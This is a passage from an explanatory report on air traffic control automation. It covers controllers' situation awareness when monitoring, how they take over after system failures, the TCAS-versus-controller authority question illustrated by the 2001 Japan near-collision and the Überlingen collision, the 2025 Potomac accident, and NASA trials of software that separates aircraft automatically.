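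In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) used recordings of real traffic to re-create fourteen cases in which a controller at the Atlanta centre had let aircraft come too close. Twenty of the centre's controllers each watched three cases from the part of the airspace in which he was qualified. The experimenters blanked the screen two minutes before the error and again when it happened, and asked him to mark every aircraft on an empty map.

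| What the controllers reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Aircraft present that they marked on the map | 67.1% |
| Average error in position | 9.6 miles |
| Correct height, among the aircraft they marked | 59.7% |
| Correct heading, among the aircraft they marked | 48.4% |
| Aircraft that had not finished carrying out an instruction | 23.2% |
| Pairs that were too close, or soon would be | 86.2% |

On average, the controllers therefore knew the heights of only about two in five of the aircraft present. They were much better at spotting dangerous pairs, and their performance on this task did not get worse as traffic increased. They had apparently concentrated on the aircraft that mattered most. However, the experimenters did not penalize them for naming safe pairs, so a cautious controller could score well by naming many pairs.

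The low figure for unfinished instructions matters most for a takeover. If a controller does not know that an aircraft is still climbing to 31,000 feet, he may clear another aircraft through its path. But Endsley and Rodgers did not test a group that was directing the traffic, so their results do not show how much watching contributed to the low figure. A controller busy directing traffic might forget many of these details too if somebody blanked his screen.

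In *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight* (2001), Duley, Masalonis and colleagues tested whether controllers would notice when aircraft meant to keep themselves apart failed to do so. In half-hour sessions with 11 or 17 aircraft, the controllers had difficulty detecting conflicts. In a similar simulation, experienced controllers also tried a program that helped them find conflicts. They performed better and had a lower workload when it was reliable. But when it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than without it.

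However, the Atlanta controllers did about as well without flight strips as with them, and Willems and Truitt cite other studies in which less interaction with strips did no harm or even helped. But those controllers still chose heights and headings themselves. Taking away a controller's clerical work probably affects his knowledge of the traffic less than taking away his decisions.

### When the automation misses a conflict

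Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students on a simplified air traffic control task and divided them into two equal groups. For one group, the program only highlighted aircraft at the same height whose paths converged, and the students had to decide which pairs would come too close. For the other, the program resolved conflicts by itself. In both groups, the program missed six of the thirty conflicts over ninety minutes, and the students had to resolve those themselves.

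Doing less of the work made the students slower. Those whose program normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the ones it missed, and an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in that time. There is no clear evidence that doing less also made them more likely to fail, because the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they fixed.

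Students were less likely to fix a missed conflict when their workload rose above their own average. This was true even in the more automated group, which does not fit the simple idea that watchers fail because they have too little to do. The study also failed to reproduce some of the researchers' earlier results. In the earlier study, students reacted more slowly when their trust in the automation increased, but in the new one they did not.

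The faults in a French simulation were closer to those that might worry real controllers. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of twenty professional controllers and could use the data from seventeen. The controllers worked for eight minutes with a set of automatic tools, eight without them, and eight in which the tools came back but malfunctioned. For example, the program marked aircraft as if it were resolving a conflict between them when it was not.

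Controllers performed better when the researchers' measures of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort were more closely connected. But the experiment is a better test of the brain measurements than of whether controllers can take over. The performance score combined an expert's ratings, the controllers' ratings of themselves and how quickly they answered a pop-up question about how they were doing. It did not measure how long they took to find a conflict that the program had wrongly marked as solved. All the controllers also faced the malfunctions last, when they may have been more tired.

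### What a short simulation can show

Simulation is the only safe way to make a control system fail on purpose. A small sample is enough to reveal a large effect, but it cannot show that takeovers are safe. Even if 17 per cent of takeovers normally failed, sixteen controllers who each took over once would all succeed about one time in twenty. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fail would require about 3,000 takeovers without a failure.

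The failures in these simulations are also far too frequent. The students' program missed a conflict every fifteen minutes on average. According to Endsley and Rodgers, American en route centres recorded 430 controller errors in 1993 while handling 37,170,000 aircraft, or about one error per 86,000 aircraft. If a computer made mistakes at that rate, a controller watching it handle thirty aircraft an hour would go almost 2,900 hours between mistakes. Participants in an experiment usually expect something to happen, but a controller might not after two thousand quiet hours.

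Half-hour sessions are also too short to show what happens over a working day. The review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* notes that controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours. These experiments cannot measure loss of skill either, because the students had no professional skills to lose and Willems and Truitt's controllers had controlled live traffic for an average of 11.7 of the previous twelve months. Those controllers were like Bainbridge's former manual operators, whose skills were still fresh.

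These features probably make takeovers look easier than they would be, but using an invented sector may have the opposite effect, because controllers may do worse there than in a sector they have known for years. There is fairly good evidence that people who only watch know less about busy traffic, and that people who rely on automation react more slowly when it misses something. The evidence is much weaker on whether a controller could take charge of a whole sector after a complete failure, because none of these experiments tested that.

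### How long it takes to rebuild the picture

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows why the amount of traffic matters so much. Suppose that a controller who has been watching needs five seconds to take in each aircraft's position, height and direction. Suppose also that, if nobody gives any instructions, two of fifteen aircraft will come too close after ten minutes on average.

If the same airspace holds 45 aircraft instead of 15, the controller has three times as many to watch. But there are more than nine times as many pairs, so two aircraft will come too close in less than a ninth of the time.

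| | 15 aircraft | 45 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take in all the aircraft | 75 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Number of pairs | 105 | 990 |
| Average time before two aircraft come too close | 600 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Chance that this happens before he has finished | 12% | 97% |

If the 45 aircraft were spread over three times as much airspace, the average time would rise to 191 seconds and the chance would fall to 69 per cent, which is still far too high. Five seconds per aircraft may also be optimistic. The relief controllers in Paris took roughly that long per aircraft, and rarely more than a minute in total, but they had paper strips and a colleague who knew the traffic. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to choose and give instructions.

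A controller could therefore plausibly take over fifteen aircraft, but he would need some extra time to take over 45 safely. The TRW engineers had expected each person to look after even more, about 56. The computer could provide this time by always keeping aircraft on paths that will stay clear for several minutes. If the paths stayed clear for five minutes after a failure, the controller would finish looking at all 45 aircraft with 75 seconds to spare.

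All this assumes that the controller knows at once that the computer has failed. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a system that hides a growing problem may leave people no time to correct it. When the failure is not obvious, the controller also has to decide whether to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* by explaining the rules of a future system to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers. Aircraft would have more freedom to choose their paths, and controllers would manage only the exceptions. A controller who steps in early may disrupt safe traffic, but if he waits until he is sure, it may be too late to help.

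### Keeping a watcher in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for lost skill was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Some may want to do this anyway, as she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual. An air traffic controller could direct aircraft himself in quiet hours, but practice with perhaps 15 aircraft would not prepare him to take over 45.

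A controller could practise with heavier traffic in a simulator, but nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators trained in general problem-solving as well as fixed responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She also warned against making the computer fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

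A more recent idea is to measure the controller's attention and give him more to do when it fades. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that uses brain signals and eye movements to estimate his vigilance, and adjusts the level of automation to match. This might prevent boredom, but the system needs to act before he loses track of the traffic, or it will give work to somebody who is not ready for it. The system also cannot restore skills he has lost over several years.

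### Designing for failure

Training prepares controllers for a computer failure, but designers can also make the failure easier to handle. An industrial plant can often shut down automatically, but aircraft have to keep flying, as Bainbridge pointed out, so an air traffic system needs a way to keep operating.

| Design | What happens after a failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backup radar display with hand-placed markers | Controllers keep directing traffic, but have to identify the aircraft by hand | It works only with as much traffic as people can handle |
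| Automatic thinning of traffic, as planned for AERA | The computer reduces the traffic until people can handle it | It takes time, and part of the system must still work |
| Independent backup software | Another program keeps the aircraft apart | Both programs may have the same fault or receive the same bad data |

The backup display suited controllers in the early 1980s because they already had a plan for the traffic when they had to go back to marking blips by hand. A controller who had only been watching would have no plan to work from, even with the same blips and markers.

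Thinning out the traffic, as AERA's designers wanted, takes time. Suppose a sector holds 45 aircraft, evenly spread along their routes, and each takes fifteen minutes to cross it. If no more enter, three will leave every minute, so it will take ten minutes to get down to 15 aircraft. Something has to keep the aircraft apart during those ten minutes, and neighbouring sectors have to find room for the traffic that cannot enter. Thinning therefore helps after a partial failure, but it cannot replace a backup if the whole computer stops.

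In its argument with RAND, the FAA preferred backup software, which could take over immediately no matter how many aircraft there were. But a second copy of the same program protects only against broken equipment, because any fault in the program will be in both copies.

### Britain in 2023 and Newark in 2025

The software that received flight plans in Britain failed on 28 August 2023. An airline had filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and the route included two points with the same name, thousands of miles apart. The software could not work out which part of the route crossed British airspace, so it shut down to avoid passing wrong information to controllers. The backup then received the same plan and shut down too, all within about twenty seconds.

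Controllers still had radar and radio, and the system already held flight plans for about the next four hours. Staff could enter new plans by hand, but much more slowly than the software could. NATS, which runs en route control in Britain, therefore limited the number of flights. Airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, and the failure disrupted over 700,000 passengers' journeys, but controllers kept the aircraft safely apart.

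This failure was much easier to handle than the sudden takeover in the calculation, because it was obvious and the stored plans gave staff hours to reduce the traffic. The software that failed kept records, while controllers decided where aircraft should go, both before and after it stopped.

The controllers handling aircraft approaching Newark, near New York, had much less warning on 28 April 2025. They lost radar and radio contact for about ninety seconds. Their radar screens went dark again on 9 May, for about as long. The FAA had moved them from Long Island to Philadelphia the year before, and their radar data came over telecommunications lines from New York. After the failures, the agency reduced flights at Newark and began to install new lines and a temporary backup system.

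An aircraft flying at 240 knots covers six nautical miles in ninety seconds, twice the distance controllers commonly need between aircraft near an airport. The controllers could not see the traffic or speak to the pilots, but no aircraft collided. The controllers knew what they had planned for each flight, and the pilots had clearances to follow. When the display came back, the controllers could compare it with what they expected. The outage was still dangerous, because a pilot with a problem could not have reached them, and they could not have corrected a mistake.

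If a computer that had been making the decisions failed, the controller might have the opposite problem. His radar and radio could be working perfectly, but he would not know why one aircraft was at 28,000 feet or which of two others was about to turn. Neither of these failures shows how well he would cope, because people had been making the decisions in both.

The controller might also lose instructions that the computer had not yet sent to pilots. AERA would have held each instruction until the aircraft reached the right point on its route. If the computer had failed a minute before that, the aircraft would have continued towards a conflict that the program had already solved, and the controller would have had to find it himself. Designers could reduce this danger by keeping a list of planned instructions on separate equipment. They could also have the computer send instructions earlier,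 but then it would have to correct more of them when the traffic changed.

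## Who should be obeyed when the computer and the controller disagree?

Since the 1990s, airliners have carried a computer that can command a pilot to climb while a controller is telling the pilot to descend. It is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of ground equipment and so keeps running when a control centre loses its radar. A collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and three years later the FAA made TCAS compulsory for large airliners. European countries began to require it in 2000.

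### How TCAS works

TCAS sends a radio signal that triggers the transponders of nearby aircraft, and their replies normally include their heights. The computer works out each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, and its rough direction from a directional antenna. Once a second, it estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. If that time is short and the aircraft are too close in height, two alerts follow, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU.

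Above 20,000 feet, the first alert comes about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. This alert, called a traffic advisory, is a recorded voice calling "Traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on a cockpit display. It helps the pilots look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre because of it. The second alert comes at about 35 seconds and is a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. Warning times are shorter at lower heights, down to 20 seconds for the first alert and 15 for the second, according to the FAA.

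If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend. TCAS never commands a turn, and it cannot measure direction precisely enough to work out which way the other aircraft is heading.

Suppose two aircraft are level at 36,000 feet, seven nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, or twelve miles a minute. They will meet in 35 seconds. TCAS assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. Since reaching that rate also takes time, each aircraft can change its height by about 700 feet before they meet. If both crews obey, they will pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one obeys and the other stays level, the gap will be about 700 feet. But if one obeys and the other does the opposite of what TCAS commands, they will still be at the same height.

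The pilot flies the manoeuvre himself, so TCAS is only at level 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer suggests one action. The rules determine whether he may refuse the suggestion, but in 2001 they were unclear.

### The near-collision over Japan

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing from Tokyo towards 39,000 feet. A DC-10 of the same airline was approaching at 37,000. A trainee controller was handling the sector with a supervisor beside him, and both had forgotten about the DC-10.

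Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed what happened from the recordings. A conflict alert appeared on the controllers' screen 56 seconds before the aircraft passed each other. Twelve seconds later, the trainee mixed up the two flights and told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. Seven seconds after that, TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. If the trainee had told the DC-10 to descend instead, his instruction would have agreed with TCAS.

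The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS, while the 747's captain obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The control centre's recording of the 747 crew accepting the descent includes a voice calling "Climb, climb, climb". The captain later said he had already reduced power and begun to descend, and was afraid the aircraft would stall if he pulled up. He said he had also followed the instruction because he thought the controller could see the whole traffic situation.

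The controllers could not correct the mistake in time. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn, but got no reply. The supervisor then took over and told flight 957 to descend, but no such flight was nearby. He also told the 747 to climb, again without a reply. In the last few seconds the 747's captain pushed the nose down further, and the two aircraft, with 677 people on board, missed each other. They passed 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally and 20 to 60 metres apart vertically, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The manoeuvre injured 100 of the 427 people on the 747, nine of them seriously.

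### The Überlingen collision

The Japanese commission's final report is dated 12 July 2002. Eleven days earlier, two aircraft had collided in similar circumstances near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and the Zurich centre was controlling them.

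One controller in Zurich was responsible for the centre's whole airspace because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time habit that managers had tolerated for years. The controller was also handling a late Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, so he had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies. Technicians were working on the computer system that night, so the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were out of service.

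The neighbouring centre at Karlsruhe received its own conflict warning 128 seconds before the collision. Controllers there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not reach the responsible controller. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with him first. Fitts and colleagues had proposed in 1951 that the best-informed person should decide, but the Karlsruhe controllers knew about the danger and had no authority to act.

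The table is based on the BFU report.

| Seconds before the collision | Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | | |
| 36 | Controller finishes the instruction | TCAS commands a climb as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the pilot begins it about two seconds later |
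| 33 | | Copilot points out the climb command; the instructor in charge replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 32 | An audible conflict warning sounds, but nobody hears it | | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | Instructor acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the pilot complies |
| 19 | Controller says the other aircraft is ahead to the right, but it is to the left | Instructor searches to the right | |
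| 13 | Controller does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the aircraft keeps descending | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The recorded heights suggest that either plan would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller's plan required. If the Tupolev had climbed, as the computer instructed, or even stayed level, the Boeing would have passed more than 600 feet below it, even without the command to descend faster.

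The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. Their flight manual called controllers' instructions and the crew's own lookout the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS an additional aid. It only recommended following a climb command, although it also prohibited manoeuvres against a command. The pilots had passed a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator and, according to the airline, had never experienced a real alert. The controller had also told them the reason for his instruction, which was crossing traffic, whereas TCAS gave only a command.

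The disagreement also made matters worse. The crew did not answer the controller's first instruction, apparently because they were discussing the climb command, so the controller repeated it. The second instruction ended their discussion and confirmed the instructor's decision to descend.

### Why pilots now obey TCAS

The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned in one document that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a resolution advisory, but said in another that nothing in its procedures should prevent pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". European guidance from 1998 was clearer and advised pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instruction.

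The Japanese and German investigators both asked ICAO to settle the question. ICAO accepted their recommendations and amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. A resolution advisory now takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Pilots may still refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft. American guidance already included this exception in 2001.

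This rule exists partly because TCAS is faster. It can command both crews at the same time, whereas the Zurich controller took almost eight seconds to give one instruction to one crew. TCAS also has fresher information about distance and height. A long-range radar may take about ten seconds to turn once, and in that time an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute loses more than 300 feet.

The most important reason for obeying the computer is coordination. At Überlingen either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it. A rule of always obeying the controller would also have been consistent, but it would only work if the controller had noticed the danger and both crews had heard the instruction. When a resolution advisory is issued, the controller has often noticed too late or not at all.

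Under ICAO's procedures, once a pilot leaves his clearance to follow a resolution advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again once he has acknowledged the crew's report that it has returned to its clearance, or once he has acknowledged that it is returning and has issued a new clearance. FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that ignores TCAS "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

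### Objections to the rule

The controller may not know that TCAS has issued a command. In 2002, aircraft had equipment that could send this information to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated the link, so controllers had to rely on busy pilots to tell them. The Boeing's crew did not report their descent until 23 seconds after the command began, partly because the radio channel was in use, and the controller did not hear them. In Japan, the DC-10's crew reported theirs ten seconds after the aircraft had passed each other, and left out their flight number. ICAO's procedures told controllers not to interfere with a TCAS manoeuvre once a pilot had reported it, but this could not help controllers who had received no report.

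TCAS also issues unnecessary commands. Like the controllers' conflict alert, it has no information that a climbing aircraft is about to level off a thousand feet below another, so it may command the upper aircraft to climb. That aircraft's pilot then has to leave a height that the controller had kept clear for him, and may come closer to other traffic.

*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, notes that such alerts still occur despite improvements to the software. It also cites FAA studies which found that a newer system, ACAS Xa, would reduce alerts by 65 per cent and improve safety by 20 per cent. This suggests that many of today's alerts are unnecessary, but a pilot with 35 seconds left has no reliable way to tell which ones. An unnecessary climb usually does far less harm than ignoring a real warning.

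A crew that obeys a correct command can still die if the other crew does not obey its own. At Überlingen, the Boeing's pilots did what TCAS required. The version of TCAS in both aircraft could reverse a command when the situation changed, but it did not, although both aircraft were descending at almost the same height. EUROCONTROL later identified a problem with how TCAS reversed its commands. According to the FAA, the next version, 7.1, improved reversals when one aircraft follows another up or down.

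Accidents are a poor guide to how often pilots obey, because investigators mostly see the cases that went wrong. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that monitoring in Europe after 2000 found many incorrect responses to one command, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Pilots were supposed to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but in these cases they increased it. Counting mistakes doesn't show how often pilots complied, but it did reveal a fault in the wording, and version 7.1 replaced the command with "Level off, level off".

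The 2003 rule did not completely end the older habit of following the controller. In a serious incident that Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, one crew at first followed TCAS but then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Twenty-one years after the Japanese incident, the ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) still gave "follow the RA" (resolution advisory) as its most important lesson.

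### The alerts before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army helicopter near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Both the controller and the jet's pilots had received an alert, but neither alert included a command to manoeuvre.

The jet was approaching the airport from the south at night while the helicopter flew down the Potomac River. Almost two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The instructor on board said he could see it and asked for visual separation, which meant his crew would keep clear of it by eye. The controller agreed. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet, one of several aircraft whose lights were visible to the south.

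A conflict alert appeared on the controller's display 26 seconds before the collision. Six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots briefly pressed a transmit switch, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor on the helicopter again said he had the aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller again agreed.

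The alert left the controller to decide what to do. FAA rules required him to warn pilots immediately if he believed their aircraft were dangerously close, and to offer them another course if possible. But conflict alerts were common at this tower. Over the previous half-hour, they were audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions, and they sometimes continued after a controller had dealt with the problem. The display also gave the same signal for minor conflicts and imminent collisions. The controller was busy with both helicopters and aeroplanes, and the helicopter's crew had told him they could see the jet. He therefore had a plausible reason to think this alert was another harmless one.

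The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, when the jet was 448 feet above the ground. The helicopter was then about a nautical mile away, and the two aircraft were closing at some 200 knots. But TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below about 900 feet during a descent, and the airline's rules prohibited pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. The jet's pilots could only look for the helicopter, which was hard to see against the city lights. In a January 2026 presentation, NTSB staff pointed out that the controller had never told the pilots about the helicopter, and that they could not hear its crew because helicopters used a separate frequency. The jet's pilots apparently saw it only about a second before impact.

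Designers set the height limit because, when they developed TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger false commands in aircraft that were landing. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit in response. The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa and a lower limit, and found that commands to the jet's crew would have reduced the risk of a collision by more than 90 per cent. This is strong evidence for this particular encounter. But a lower limit could produce false commands close to the ground, so the board asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

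The helicopter had no TCAS. Its crew carried tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually look at them on low flights along the river, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' sound. In another simulation, described in the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), investigators gave the helicopter a collision-avoidance system still in development. This more than halved the risk of a near-collision, even without changing the limit on the jet.

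The alerts were the last protection against a danger that the FAA had created. The NTSB began its findings on the probable cause with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route, and its excessive reliance on pilots keeping apart by eye. The NTSB also cited the tower's failure to give safety alerts to the two crews, and listed the limits of the cockpit systems as a contributing factor.

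### Authority by the time remaining

The 2003 rule divides authority by how much time is left before a possible collision. The controller decides when there are several minutes left, because he knows the aircraft's routes, the weather and the other traffic, and can choose a solution that takes them all into account. With about half a minute left, a quick command that both crews follow is more useful than this wider knowledge. TCAS then takes precedence until it announces that the aircraft are clear of conflict, after which the pilots return to their clearances.

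This is a sensible division, but it is least reliable when authority changes. In Japan, the controller finished his instruction two or three seconds before the resolution advisories, and the controller at Überlingen finished as they began. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since a controller who notices a conflict late will tend to speak at about the time TCAS reacts. The pilot may then have to reverse a manoeuvre he has just started. An automatic message could alert the controller to the TCAS command, but only after TCAS had issued it, and he would still need time to read the message.

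A controller who notices a conflict this late can reduce the danger by giving a turn instead of a change of height. A pilot can often turn as the controller asks while climbing or descending as TCAS commands, and the manufacturer's guide already allowed pilots to follow both when possible. The Japanese trainee gave the DC-10 instructions to turn, but its crew did not respond.

The principle also depends on equipment that may be missing or broken. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and cannot coordinate with one that has no TCAS. Airliners carry only one TCAS computer, and in 2002 the rules allowed them to fly for up to ten days after it failed. Near the ground, authority may never pass to the computer. Over the Potomac, the controller's alert appeared 26 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for TCAS to command a climb, so any instruction to avoid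 the helicopter still had to come from him.

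## What happened in trials where software separated the aircraft?

In the early 2000s Heinz Erzberger and Russell Paielli, engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, proposed that ground computers make many of the decisions that controllers make before TCAS intervenes. Under their Advanced Airspace Concept, as under AERA, a computer would send routine clearances to aircraft without a controller approving them first.

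The software was meant to fit more aircraft into the same airspace. Planners expected American traffic to triple by 2025, according to *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008), so NASA tested its software with two and three times the usual number of aircraft. Traffic has grown far less than the planners expected.

### A planner and a safety check

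The concept uses two programs. The first looks for conflicts up to about fifteen minutes ahead and solves them with changes to an aircraft's route or height. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies the type of conflict, such as one aircraft climbing towards another in level flight, and ranks the possible changes to either aircraft.
2. It sketches a simple path for each change.
3. It turns the first sketch into a complete path, allowing for the atmosphere, the aircraft's performance and operating procedures, and checks that the aircraft can fly it.
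4. It compares this path with the rest of the traffic.

If a path fails the third or fourth step, the program tries the next one on the list. The version Homola tested tried turns first, adding one point to the side of the aircraft's route and another where the aircraft would rejoin it. If this did not work or the detour was too long, the program looked for a free altitude above the aircraft, then below it. It usually moved an aircraft that was passing through, so that arrivals and departures could continue undisturbed.

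The second program, TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assisted Flight Environment), deals with conflicts less than about three minutes away. The first program may have missed them, or an aircraft may not have followed its planned path. TSAFE works out a turn that will keep the aircraft apart, without looking for an efficient route, and sends it over a separate, high-priority data link. Erzberger and Paielli wanted the two programs to be independent, so that a fault in the planning software would not also disable the short-term check. If both failed, the aircraft would still have TCAS.

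A late turn has to be much sharper than an early one. Suppose an aircraft flying at 480 knots has to move about seven nautical miles to one side. Five minutes before the conflict, it has 40 miles to do so, and a turn of ten degrees is enough. Two minutes before, it has only 16 miles, so it has to turn about 26 degrees and is more likely to head towards other traffic.

### Solving conflicts with and without advice

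Homola compared three ways of solving conflicts. In all of them, software found the conflicts and highlighted the aircraft involved. In the manual runs, people worked out the solutions themselves, using a tool to try out a new path before sending it. In the interactive runs, they could also ask the first NASA program for a solution and accept, change or reject it. In the automatic runs, the program acted alone.

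Only four of the nine participants were controllers, all of them retired. Four others were pilots who had recently graduated from a university aviation course, and one was a student preparing to train as a controller. Each worked twelve half-hour runs, with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft at a time in two combined sectors. They had no other duties, and the display dimmed every aircraft that was not in conflict.

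| Average per half-hour run | Current traffic | Double | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation, manual | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Losses of separation, with advice | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Losses of separation, automatic | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| Peak workload from 1 to 7, manual | 1.3 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| Peak workload from 1 to 7, with advice | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Solutions that people with access to advice worked on | 7 | 63 | 109 |
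| Share of these for which they asked for advice | 73% | 86% | 96% |
| Share of the advice that they changed | 9% | 7% | 3% |

All three methods worked with current traffic. With triple traffic, people without advice lost separation almost once a minute, and one of the retired controllers abandoned both of his runs. Losses were at least 85 per cent lower when people had advice or the program worked alone. Sideways detours at triple traffic were also shorter, adding an average of 5.7 nautical miles with advice and 5.8 with the program alone, compared with 11.6 without advice.

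Four losses of separation in half an hour would still be far too many in a real sector, but this trial tested only the first half of NASA's concept. When a conflict was less than two minutes away, it dropped off the list and the program stopped searching for a solution. In the full design, TSAFE would have taken over at that point.

The results also do not show whether the program was safer alone or with a person. It had more losses of separation alone than with a person at double traffic, but fewer at triple. Homola ran the program alone only once on each of two scenarios per traffic level, because he assumed it would do the same thing every time. The program also did not act until a conflict was eight minutes away, while people could begin at twelve.

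As traffic grew, people asked the software for advice more often and changed it less. Homola suggested that they found the advice increasingly acceptable, but their ratings of it fell. A lack of time would explain both results. At triple traffic they worked on a new solution about every sixteen seconds, and could hardly have examined each suggestion properly before approving it. Software that officially only advises may end up making most of the decisions when a sector is busy.

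### Three hours of heavy traffic

*Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes trials at Ames in early 2010. On four afternoons, researchers ran three-hour scenarios, long enough to include boredom, fatigue and changes of shift. The paper reports fifteen participants, all active or recently retired controllers and supervisors, but its detailed list adds up to thirteen. The controllers staffed eight high-altitude sectors around Kansas City and Indianapolis, in one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks. Each scenario contained either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft. One sector, with a normal limit of 18 aircraft, held as many as 62 at once.

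This time both NASA programs were running, and each could act without a controller. The planning program sent its solution directly to the aircraft unless it would cause too much delay, too long a detour or too large a change of height, in which case the controller decided. TSAFE sent its turns two minutes before a predicted loss of separation. Pilots could ask for a new path, and if it was free of conflicts, the computer approved it without involving the controller. The controllers dealt with storms, arrival times at busy airports and whatever the software could not solve.

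The researchers had arranged the traffic so that aircraft would come too close 1,450 times if nobody acted. Aircraft actually came too close 42 times, so people and software together prevented 97 per cent of the losses of separation. In 34 of the 42 cases, the aircraft came within 4.5 miles of each other, when the minimum was five. The researchers looked for causes in recordings of the screens and radio messages, and attributed some losses to more than one cause.

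| Cause | Share of the 42 losses |
|---|---|
| Software found the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64% |
| An aircraft met new traffic after a TSAFE turn | 24% |
| The planned solution was inadequate | 19% |
| The controller and the software both acted, and their solutions clashed | 12% |
| The controller made an error | 12% |
| Someone playing a pilot made a mistake | 5% |

Most of the trouble therefore came from the software. In 33 of the 42 cases, at least one aircraft was climbing or descending, which makes its path harder to predict. Prevot and colleagues thought a wider safety margin in the search for conflicts would probably prevent many of the milder cases. The most serious cases also involved TSAFE turns and controllers' errors.

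The four scenarios contained 10,552 aircraft, with about one loss of separation for every 250, compared with one controller error per 86,000 in American en route centres in 1993. The comparison is rough because the researchers had packed the sectors with traffic and set aircraft on conflicting paths. Even so, the software was far from ready to separate real aircraft. Prevot and colleagues concluded that automated separation could be effective and acceptable "with further refinements". Their results show that it could handle very heavy traffic, but give much weaker evidence that it was safe.

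### When people still stepped in

The automation had removed most of the steady work, so controllers' workload depended mainly on storms and arrival schedules, and hardly at all on the number of aircraft. After quiet periods they called the work "dull and boring" and said they "never had to step in", but they described it as "pretty intense" when there had been storms and many arrivals.

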